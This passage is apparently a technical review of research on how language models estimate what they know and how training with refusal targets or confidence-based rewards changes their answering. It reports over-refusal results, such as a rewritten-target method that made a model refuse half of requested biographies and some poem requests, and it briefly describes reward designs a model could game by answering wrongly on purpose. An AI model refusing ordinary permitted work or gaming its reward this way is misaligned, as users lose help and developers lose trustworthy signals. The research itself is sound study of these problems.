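Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error because it stays close to the average accuracy. A developer who chose an estimator by calibration error alone would therefore pick stated confidence, even though it is the worst at separating known from unknown questions. The probe performs almost as well as agreement and uses a fraction of the computation per question. However, these models have at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at judging their own answers. In the multimodal comparison, a relative of semantic entropy ranked answers best for 11 of 12 models, but P(True) performed about as well among the largest models.

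Wang and Zhang tested 24 estimators that need only a model's text output. Across four models and four sets of questions, none was consistently best, though estimators that compare several candidate answers generally did well, as did combinations of different signals. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 in one test and 0.46, no better than chance, in another, while P(True) ranged from 0.37 to 0.65. Developers should therefore test an estimator on the model and the kind of question they will use it for.

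### Knowledge that models do not express

All of these comparisons treat a correct reply as the sign of knowledge. But a model's weights may contain a fact that its replies never reveal. To test this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For a question, take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and let S be a method of scoring answers:

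K = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its internal activations gives a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it was missing. Their internal score was a linear probe, and their external scores were P(True) and the probability of generating the answer.

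One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. The list had two correct and four incorrect answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

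On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with P(True), which was always the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Part of the gap may exist because the probe learned from labeled answers to other questions. But those answers can't have included who makes the B58, so that information must come from the model.

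Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap in much stronger models without looking inside them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each in two ways:

- A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question.
- A fact counts as known if the model can answer all four of a set of questions without the passage. Two ask for the fact as the article states it and two ask in reverse, as in "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" instead of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?"

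In each case, the model has to be right in more than half of eight attempts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. When models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. The definitions widen the gap somewhat, because one success is enough for a fact to count as encoded, while one failure is enough for it not to count as known. But the pattern of errors also suggests a recall problem. Models were worse at answering reverse questions than direct ones, but no worse at reverse questions when they could pick the answer from a list.

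*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests recall by giving the model only the first token (a word or word fragment) of the correct answer and letting it complete the rest. For Neptune, the cue might be "Gal". The paper also uses wrong first tokens as a control, to check that the cue isn't simply making any answer of that type more likely.

Given these results, if model B never says "Galle" in 1,000 attempts, we can correctly predict that it will fail, but the fact labeled "unknown" may still be in its weights. The label can also change when the developer lets the model reason first. When the developer is choosing whether to train the model to answer or abstain, it makes sense to measure what the model can produce under the conditions in which people will use it. But a developer who assumes that "unknown" facts are absent from the weights may train a model to refuse questions when it only needed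 help with recall.

### Tests that do not rely on self-report

An estimator can show that information about a model's knowledge exists without showing that the model can act on it. Psychologists face a similar problem with animals, which can't describe their confidence, and often solve it by letting the animal skip a trial. Ackerman adapted this method to language models.

In the Delegate Game (Ackerman, ICLR 2026), a model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions each, and the model learns how often the teammate was right. For each new question, the model then chooses whether to answer or delegate, aiming for the highest team score. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

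A model might also delegate whatever looks difficult, so Ackerman controlled for the question's topic, length and difficulty. For some models, the controls included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models released in 2024 and 2025, the correlation between a model's choices and whether it had answered correctly before was at most 0.3 after these adjustments. The correlation with the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities reached nearly 0.5. The second correlation is a better test of self-monitoring, because a model can only act on the confidence it has, even if it is misplaced.

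Newer models generally did better, but few used the ability well. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team outscored its better player working alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Some models delegated too rarely even when the teammate had been right every time, which suggests that training had taught them to answer by default.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told each model that its earlier answer was wrong, without revealing that answer, and asked for a different one. In a control condition, the model was told only that its answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Only three OpenAI models showed this effect on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that Ackerman could not explain by other strategies,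 such as adding randomness. State-dependent training therefore has some self-monitoring to build on, but these models used it weakly and inconsistently.

### Why the model is unsure

Developers can't tell from a low confidence score what the model should do next. If the model lacks a fact, it should abstain or look it up, but if the question is unclear, it should ask the user what they mean. Semantic entropy can't distinguish these cases, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Ten replies to "What is the population of Springfield?" may differ because the model hasn't learned the figure or because it answers for a different town each time.

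Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can tell why they can't answer a question. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, contains over 3,500 questions, and a model must answer each one or give it one of two labels. "Data uncertain" means that the question is ambiguous, lacks information or has no objective answer. "Model uncertain" means that the question has a definite answer that the model can't determine. The data-uncertain questions include math problems with a missing condition and questions from SelfAware, the dataset of unanswerable questions that Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*.

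"Data uncertain" is an input-based target, while "model uncertain" is state-dependent, because it is correct only for answerable questions that the model being tested fails to answer. Ren and colleagues scored each label with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model uses the label for most of the questions where it is correct and for few others.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy (%) | F1, data uncertain | F1, model uncertain |
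|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Knowledge | 5.4 | 69.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Knowledge | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o | Knowledge | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | Reasoning | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, with thinking | Reasoning | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, with thinking | Reasoning | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |

On the knowledge questions, most of the 18 models were better at recognizing flawed questions than at recognizing their own limits, and accuracy predicted neither well. The two versions of Qwen3-235B show the sharpest contrast. They failed about the same share of reasoning problems, but the version that reasons at length before answering almost never attributed a failure to itself. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning leads models to expect that they can solve every problem, so they blame the question when they fail. GPT-5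 mini also reasons at length but had the highest score of all, so this isn't inevitable.

Models mistook gaps in their own knowledge for flaws in the question, and also made the reverse mistake. When asked which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's dragon page on a leap day before 2008, models that didn't know the answer called the question vague. When given a word problem without enough information to solve it, they invented symbols for the missing quantities and then blamed their own inability to work them out. A model that makes the first mistake will ask the user for clarification that can't help, and one that makes the second may search for a number that doesn't exist.

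Reinforcement learning on 5,000 math problems, some too hard and others missing a condition, reduced these errors. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, F1 for "model uncertain" rose from 23.3 to 53.5 on reasoning questions and from 7.6 to 20.7 on knowledge questions.

### Choosing an estimator

A developer with reference answers and access to the model's activations can use repeated sampling to label some of the questions, then fit a probe to those labels and use it to label the rest. Without reference answers, agreement among the model's sampled answers is usually the best substitute. The table compares the options.

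| Estimator | Access needed | Cost per question | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over samples | Text output and reference answers | 10–30 replies, plus grading | Counts lucky guesses as knowledge; changes with the prompt |
| Semantic entropy | Text output | About ten replies, plus comparisons of meaning | Treats consistent errors as knowledge and unclear questions as ignorance |
| P(True) | Output probabilities | One reply and one short check | Accepts the model's own wrong answers; poorly calibrated without examples |
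| P(IK) | Weights, and reference answers for training | One pass, after training on sampled replies | Poorly calibrated on new kinds of question |
| Stated confidence | Text output | One reply | Clusters near the maximum; changes with the wording of the request |
| Linear probe | Activations, and labels for fitting | One pass, after fitting | Repeats errors in its labels; may respond to the question's wording |

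## Supervised training on known and unknown questions

Once a developer can estimate what a model knows, the simplest next step is to change its fine-tuning data. The developer sorts the examples into known and unknown, changes the targets of the unknown ones and trains as usual. Researchers have tried replacing those targets with "I don't know", marking them as uncertain, giving them less weight and deleting the unknown facts from them. Training a model on facts it doesn't know can make it invent others, and all these methods address that problem.

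### The effect of training on unknown facts

When Schulman made this argument in 2023, nobody had tested it with familiar and unfamiliar facts kept apart. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did so with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They put each question to the model in ten prompts with different worked examples, and recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. This gave four groups of questions:

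- Highly known (24%): the most likely answer is always correct.
- Maybe known (23%): the most likely answer is correct for some prompts.
- Weakly known (17%): the most likely answer is never correct, but a random sample sometimes is.
- Unknown (36%): no answer is correct.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, always using the correct answer as the target. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned few of them, and they had done no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy had dropped. A linear formula fits the results of all the runs well (R² = 0.86):

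accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole dataset. Learning an unknown example lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it. The model also lost facts it had known well. When the training data contained only unknown questions, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

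The highest accuracy, however, came from training on "maybe known" questions alone, which gave 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known ones. This is a reason not to use a threshold as strict as ten correct answers out of ten.

Later experiments confirmed the effect in other models but support a different cause from the one Schulman gave. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained three open models on equal numbers of highly known and unknown questions. Accuracy on other highly known questions peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the unknown answers. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known questions.

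To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", reduced accuracy on real places by as much as 39 points. Codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" reduced it by at most 4. The model knew neither beforehand, so if it had just learned to guess, both should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. They cut the drop in accuracy from 15 points to 2 by penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities relative to an earlier version of itself, and the model still learned the new facts.

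The mix of known and unknown facts within each type also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies. When every fact of one type, such as what each person studied, was unknown, even a small number of these facts did serious damage. Known facts of the same type reduced the damage, and a little known data near the end of training undid much of it.

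These tests measure whether a model can still answer questions it used to answer correctly. Schulman was mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer, and whether it would say that it doesn't know. Interference can explain why a model forgets that Milan is in Italy, but the same model may also have learned to guess.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

In the basic method, which Cheng and colleagues used, developers sample about ten of the model's answers to each question and train it to respond to unknown questions with a stock refusal. A question counts as known if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold τ, which developers can lower to count more questions as known.

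Gekhman and colleagues took a training dataset in which the model didn't know the answers to half the questions, and replaced those answers with refusals. When trained on the original answers, the model got 43 of every 100 test questions right and 57 wrong. When trained on the refusals, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong and declined the rest, so it gave about seven fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. With the refusals, longer training also no longer reduced accuracy on the questions that the model answered.

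Yang and colleagues applied the method to Llama-2-Chat-13B with 8,000 trivia questions. They set τ at 0.1, so one correct answer in ten was enough for a question to count as known. They compare the model before and after training with three scores:

- Prudence: of the questions that the model answered correctly neither before nor after training, the share it now refuses.
- Over-conservativeness: of the questions that the model answered correctly before training, the share it now refuses.
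- Honesty: the average of prudence and (1 − over-conservativeness).

A model that never refuses has an honesty score of 50%, and so does one that always refuses.

They also tested two variants. The first adds a statement of confidence, in words or as a percentage, to the target for a known question. The second, "multisample", uses all ten sampled replies as training examples, with refusals replacing the wrong ones. Model A's training data would then contain nine examples with the answer "Galle" and one with "I don't know".

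| Method | Prudence (%) | Over-conservativeness (%) | Honesty (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt that permits refusal | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 71.5 |
| Basic method | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

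Accuracy here includes replies that express doubt but contain the right answer. Multisample's higher prudence may come partly from a stricter threshold for answering. A model that reproduced the proportions in its training data would tend to refuse when more than half its samples had been wrong, while the basic method taught the model to answer if at least one in ten was right.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) sorts questions using a single answer to each. It keeps the correct answer as the target even if the model got it wrong. A follow-up question asks whether the model is sure, and the target ends with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". For model B, the target would be "Galle", followed by "I am unsure". Users therefore get an answer along with a warning, and can decide whether to rely on the answer.

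The drawback is that the model still trains on facts it doesn't know, although R-Tuning's single pass through the data probably limits the harm. Also, "I am unsure" always follows a correct answer in training. The model has to learn when to express doubt from how unfamiliar the material is, because the training data includes none of the model's own mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues used a score called average precision to measure whether a model's more confident answers were more often right. On multiple-choice exam questions, LLaMA-13B scored 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 68.9% after R-Tuning. On factual questions from the ParaRel dataset, the gain was much smaller, from 94.0% to 94.4%.

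A second version of R-Tuning needs no reference answers to sort the questions. It samples ten answers to each question and labels the half of the questions with the most disagreement "unsure". This version did better than the original in all six comparisons on ParaRel but in only two of six on the exam questions. Its labels depend on how a model's uncertainty compares across questions, so even a model that knew 90% of the answers would be trained to express doubt on half the questions.

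### Degrees of knowledge

Sorting questions into known and unknown treats a question that the model gets right once in five attempts the same as one it either always or never gets right. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* instead gives each question a knowledge score k, the share of five sampled answers that a second model judges correct. The score determines how much the question counts in training:

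w = (5k + 1) / 6

A question the model always answers correctly therefore has six times the weight of one it always gets wrong. Every target is the correct answer, followed by an uncertainty marker only if k is 0.

The paper compares this method with R-Tuning on Llama 3.2-3B, using the same marker for both. The table shows how often each model marked its answers as uncertain. The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy and precision the paper reports.

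| Test set | Right answers marked: R-Tuning | Right answers marked: weighted | Wrong answers marked: R-Tuning | Wrong answers marked: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 50% | 11% | 90% | 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 75% | 22% | 90% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | 44% | 4% | 74% | 22% |

The weighted model gives fewer unnecessary warnings, which the paper presents as better expression of uncertainty. But it also gives far fewer necessary warnings, and on SciQ it gives no warning with 78% of its wrong answers. Some of the improvement therefore comes simply from the model warning less often overall.

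With equal weights, the model marked 22% of its right answers on HaluEval, so most of the drop from 50% probably comes from the labels rather than the weights. R-Tuning labels a question as unknown after one wrong answer, whereas this method requires five. The weights do seem to improve accuracy, which averaged 38.0% over the three test sets with ordinary fine-tuning, 39.2% with weights alone and 37.0% with weights and the marker.

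### Uncertain claims in a long reply

A long reply can mix facts the model knows with others it doesn't, so a single label for the whole reply is too coarse. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni et al., 2025) splits each target into separate claims and estimates the model's uncertainty about each. For every word of a claim, the method examines the other words to which the model gave high probability. The model counts as confident if most of the probability goes to words that preserve the claim's meaning, and as uncertain if much of it goes to words that contradict the claim, such as a different year.

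UNITcut and UNITref both label the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset as unfamiliar. Suppose a target reply says that Galle found Neptune in 1846 with the help of Heinrich d'Arrest, and the model is unsure about d'Arrest. UNITcut removes d'Arrest, and a second model rewrites what is left. UNITref keeps the full reply and adds a closing section that lists d'Arrest's help as uncertain. UNITref preserves the detail of the original data but leaves users to check the listed claims.

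Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers, and had it write biographies. UNITcut raised the share of true claims from 50% to 71% but made the replies less informative, lowering their score against a fixed comparison model from 15.6 to 10.0 (50 would be a tie). For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the share rose only from 50% to 54%. Training made only three passes through the data, so stopping early doesn't always prevent the harm from unfamiliar facts.

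The estimator is unsuitable for some tasks because it evaluates each claim given the text before it. If a model makes a mistake in the first step of a calculation, it can be confident about a second step that follows from the mistake. The share of claims labeled uncertain is also the same for every model, however much the model knows, as with the second version of R-Tuning.

### Knowledge in retrieved documents

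Some systems search for relevant passages before answering. They should decline only if neither the model nor the passages can supply the answer, so *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) checks both sources. Of 11,313 trivia questions in one test set, Llama-2-7B could answer 3,334 from memory, and the passages contained the answers to another 4,391. A method that considered only the model's memory would label those 4,391 questions as unknown.

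Their training data consists of pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. If either source has the answer, the correct answer is preferred to a refusal and to the wrong answers that the model gives when irrelevant passages mislead it. If neither source has the answer, the refusal is preferred even to the correct answer, which the model could only have guessed.

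Sun and colleagues started with a version of Llama-2-7B that never refused to answer and that other researchers had trained to cope with irrelevant passages. After further training, it refused 65% of the questions that neither its own knowledge nor the passages could answer. But 38% of its refusals were for questions that at least one of these sources could answer. The share of all such answerable questions it got right fell from 70.2% to 63.7%. The model also made less use of the passages. When only they contained the answer, it answered correctly 52.8% of the time, down from 61.7%.

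### Rewriting the target to fit the model

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, study methods that change the target's content so that it requires only facts the model knows. They call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. UNITcut is one such method, and they introduce two more.

Evidence Rewrite starts with a reply the model wrote before fine-tuning. A fact-checking program splits the reply into claims and looks for support for each in Wikipedia, and a second model writes a new reply from the supported claims. The method therefore treats a claim as known if the model produced it and Wikipedia supports it.

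Recall Rewrite starts with a reply written by a person. For each factual claim in it, a second model writes five questions, and the model being trained answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. The second model then removes the unknown claims and keeps the rest of the reply, including its structure and style.

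Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 3,500 conversations and asked it to write 500 biographies. The comparison includes FLAME, an earlier method that trains a model on its own unchecked replies. The numbers of unsupported claims were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Training targets | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
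| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

UNITcut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and kept almost all the supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims but also half of the supported ones, mostly because the model refused to write half the biographies. Recall Rewrite's main factuality score of 76.4% is misleading because it counts each refusal as fully correct. Of the claims the model made, 56.2% were supported, compared with 36.0% after training on the original replies.

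Recall Rewrite does teach the model to decline, because the second model writes a refusal if removing the unknown claims leaves too little to answer with. To isolate the effect of the facts, Becker and colleagues trained three models on the same prompts, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 other replies, and varied only the factual claims in those other replies. The model trained on only known claims refused 214 biographies. When half the claims were unknown, the model refused 13, and when all were unknown, it refused 4.

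This is the most direct evidence for Schulman's account. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but the unknown facts in the other replies led two of them to answer anyway. Interference between similar names doesn't readily explain that. But the experiment covers only one underlying model and one dataset, and the replies with more unknown claims also contained fewer claims overall.

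### What each method requires and costs

| Method | What the developer needs | What changes in training | Main cost in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | About ten answers per question; reference answers | Refusals replace unknown answers | Refuses 10% of questions it used to answer correctly |
| R-Tuning | One answer per question; reference answers | "Sure" or "unsure" follows the answer | Marks 44–75% of right answers as uncertain |
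| Knowledge weighting | Five answers per question; reference answers; a judge model | Well-known questions count more; a marker follows unknown answers | Gives no warning for 44–78% of wrong answers |
| UNITcut | Output probabilities; helper models | Uncertain claims disappear | Less informative replies from Llama; mixed results for Qwen |
| UNITref | Output probabilities; helper models | A list of uncertain claims follows the reply | Users have to check the listed claims |
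| Divide-Then-Align | Sampled answers; retrieved passages; a judge model | Preferred and rejected replies replace single targets | 6.5 points fewer correct answers to answerable questions |
| Evidence Rewrite | The model's own replies; reference documents; a helper model | Supported claims from the model replace the original reply | 28% fewer supported claims in biographies |
| Recall Rewrite | Ten answers per claim; a strong helper model | Unknown claims disappear | 49% fewer supported claims in biographies |

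These losses were measured on different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The effect on other tasks also varies. When Yang and colleagues tested their models on general requests such as summaries and creative writing, the average rating GPT-4 gave them barely changed, from 8.62 out of 10 to 8.56 for the multisample variant. Recall Rewrite made Qwen3-4B refuse 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, and most of those asked for creative writing. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues trained refusals only on trivia questions, while Recall Rewrite put refusals into ordinary conversations. Qwen3-4B had learned to decline requests that looked much like a request for a poem, even though a poem doesn't need many facts.

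## Rewards that make answering depend on confidence

Supervised methods require the developer to decide in advance which questions a model knows the answers to, whereas a reward can leave that decision to the model. The developer scores only the outcome (right, wrong or "I don't know") and sets the scores so that answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is likely enough to be right. To maximize its expected reward, the model has to act on its own confidence, which the developer never has to measure.

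### How a penalty sets the threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, for some t between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p > t, so t is the confidence threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. On the Neptune question, model A (p = 0.9) would average 0.6 points and should answer, while model B, which never names Galle, would lose 3 points every time it answered.

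The best policy is therefore the state-dependent rule with τ = t, and this approach uses no "known" or "unknown" labels, which could go out of date during training.

Other scores work in the same way. For any fixed rewards for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, answering pays when

p > (abstention − wrong) / (right − wrong)

If a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, it maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its confidence is above one half. If wrong answers also get 0, the reward just measures accuracy and the threshold drops to zero.

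### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

When a model is scored only on accuracy, guessing raises its expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, that this is why models still make things up after developers have trained them not to. A model that always guesses when unsure gets a higher accuracy score than an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and finished models, so they tend to select for guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing factual errors.

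The tendency to guess starts in pre-training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pre-trained model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate when used to classify statements as valid or invalid. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard to classify, and the model's rate of generating errors about them is at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors and many examples of "I don't know". But the proof assumes that the model's probabilities match its training text in a certain weak sense. Later training can break that match by teaching the model to abstain, but accuracy scores discourage abstaining.

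They propose keeping the existing tests but stating t and the penalty in every question, as some human exams do in their instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores higher under some penalties and a bold one under others. If the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every t by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds t. This is called behavioral calibration.

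Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the proposal on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One comparison involved two small OpenAI models:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
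| GPT-5-mini | Errors cost nothing, so guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Errors cost nothing, so guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models are instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. The first ranking reflected how readily each model guessed rather than how much it knew.

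The main experiment tested whether scores would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each question twice, compared their two answers and abstained if these disagreed. When the question didn't mention scoring, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

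When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, it did this by having the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The experiment therefore shows that a cautious technique no longer lowers scores when the penalties are stated, provided the technique adapts to them. It doesn't show that accuracy scores caused these models to guess in the first place.

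Stating the penalty also didn't make the models cautious enough. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

### From thresholds to stated confidence

A developer could train for behavioral calibration directly by choosing a random threshold t for each training question, stating it in the prompt and scoring the reply accordingly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, using math problems and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. The model learned to refuse, but it refused about equally often regardless of the threshold. It refused too much even at t = 0, where a wrong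 guess carries no penalty.

Their alternative removes the user's threshold t from the prompt. The model gives an answer and a stated confidence q, and a program shows the answer only if q exceeds t. The reward is the average score over all the thresholds a user might choose.

To derive it, let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Score an answer as c − t and an abstention as 0. (This is the earlier score multiplied by 1 − t, so the threshold is the same.) The program shows the answer at every threshold below q. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average score is:

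∫₀^q (c − t) dt = cq − q²/2 = c/2 − (c − q)²/2

The last step uses c² = c, since c is either 0 or 1. The term (c − q)² is the Brier score of a single answer, and c/2 doesn't depend on q, so for a given answer the model maximizes its expected reward by minimizing its expected Brier score. If its chance of being right is p, the expected reward is pq − q²/2, which is highest at q = p. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.18 on average if it reports 60% confidence, 0.135 if it reports 90% and 0.10 if it reports 100%.

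The term c/2 removes the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would get a perfect mark under the Brier score alone. With the term, that answer earns nothing, while an honest attempt earns p²/2 on average. Wu and colleagues use a reward twice this size, which has the same optimum. They also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which leads to a logarithmic score that punishes confident errors more heavily.

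They trained the model on math problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, and then on SimpleQA without further training. They compared it with GPT-5, which they only prompted to state its confidence.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B, original | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 |
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B, rewarded for accuracy | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 |
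| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B, rewarded with Brier term | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 |
| BeyondAIME | GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B, original | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B, rewarded with Brier term | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.098 |

In math, the model became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, without losing accuracy. On SimpleQA, its ranking of answers also improved, but it was still far too confident. Its Brier score was 0.341, whereas a model with the same answers that always reported 0% confidence would have scored better, at 0.058. Wu and colleagues' conclusion from SimpleQA that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge is therefore too strong.

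The same reward can train a model to report confidence in each step of a solution, even if the developer can check only the final answer. Wu and colleagues combined the confidence values for the steps into one value and applied the reward to it. Multiplying the values lets a model overstate its confidence in every step. In a wrong solution, ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which is reasonable for the whole solution but doesn't locate the error. Using the lowest value encourages the model to report low confidence in the step most likely to be wrong. After training with this method, the model's confidence values distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training.

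### Rewarding an answer together with "do you know?"

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, reward a yes-or-no report instead of a number. The model answers a trivia question in one conversation. In a separate one, it says only whether it knows the answer. A joint reward covers both replies:

| | Says "yes, I know" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
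| Answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answers wrongly | 0 | 1 |

Saying "no" always earns 1 point and saying "yes" earns 2p on average, so "yes" earns more when p is above one half. If the reward depended only on whether the two replies matched, the model could answer everything wrongly on purpose and say that it knew nothing. Under the joint reward, that strategy earns 1 point per question, less than the model can get by answering correctly and saying "yes".

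The training method, an evolution strategy, makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. It scores each copy on both questions and moves the model's weights toward those of the copies that scored best.

Park and colleagues measured the result with d′, which compares how often a model says "yes" when its answer is right with how often it does so when its answer is wrong. A value of 0 means the report carries no information, and 1 is moderate. Five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters scored between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and between 0.89 and 1.02 after, about the same as GPT-5.2 without this training (0.94). Some of the effect carried over to an ordinary prompt that allowed "I don't know". The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 78% of questions, up from 60%.

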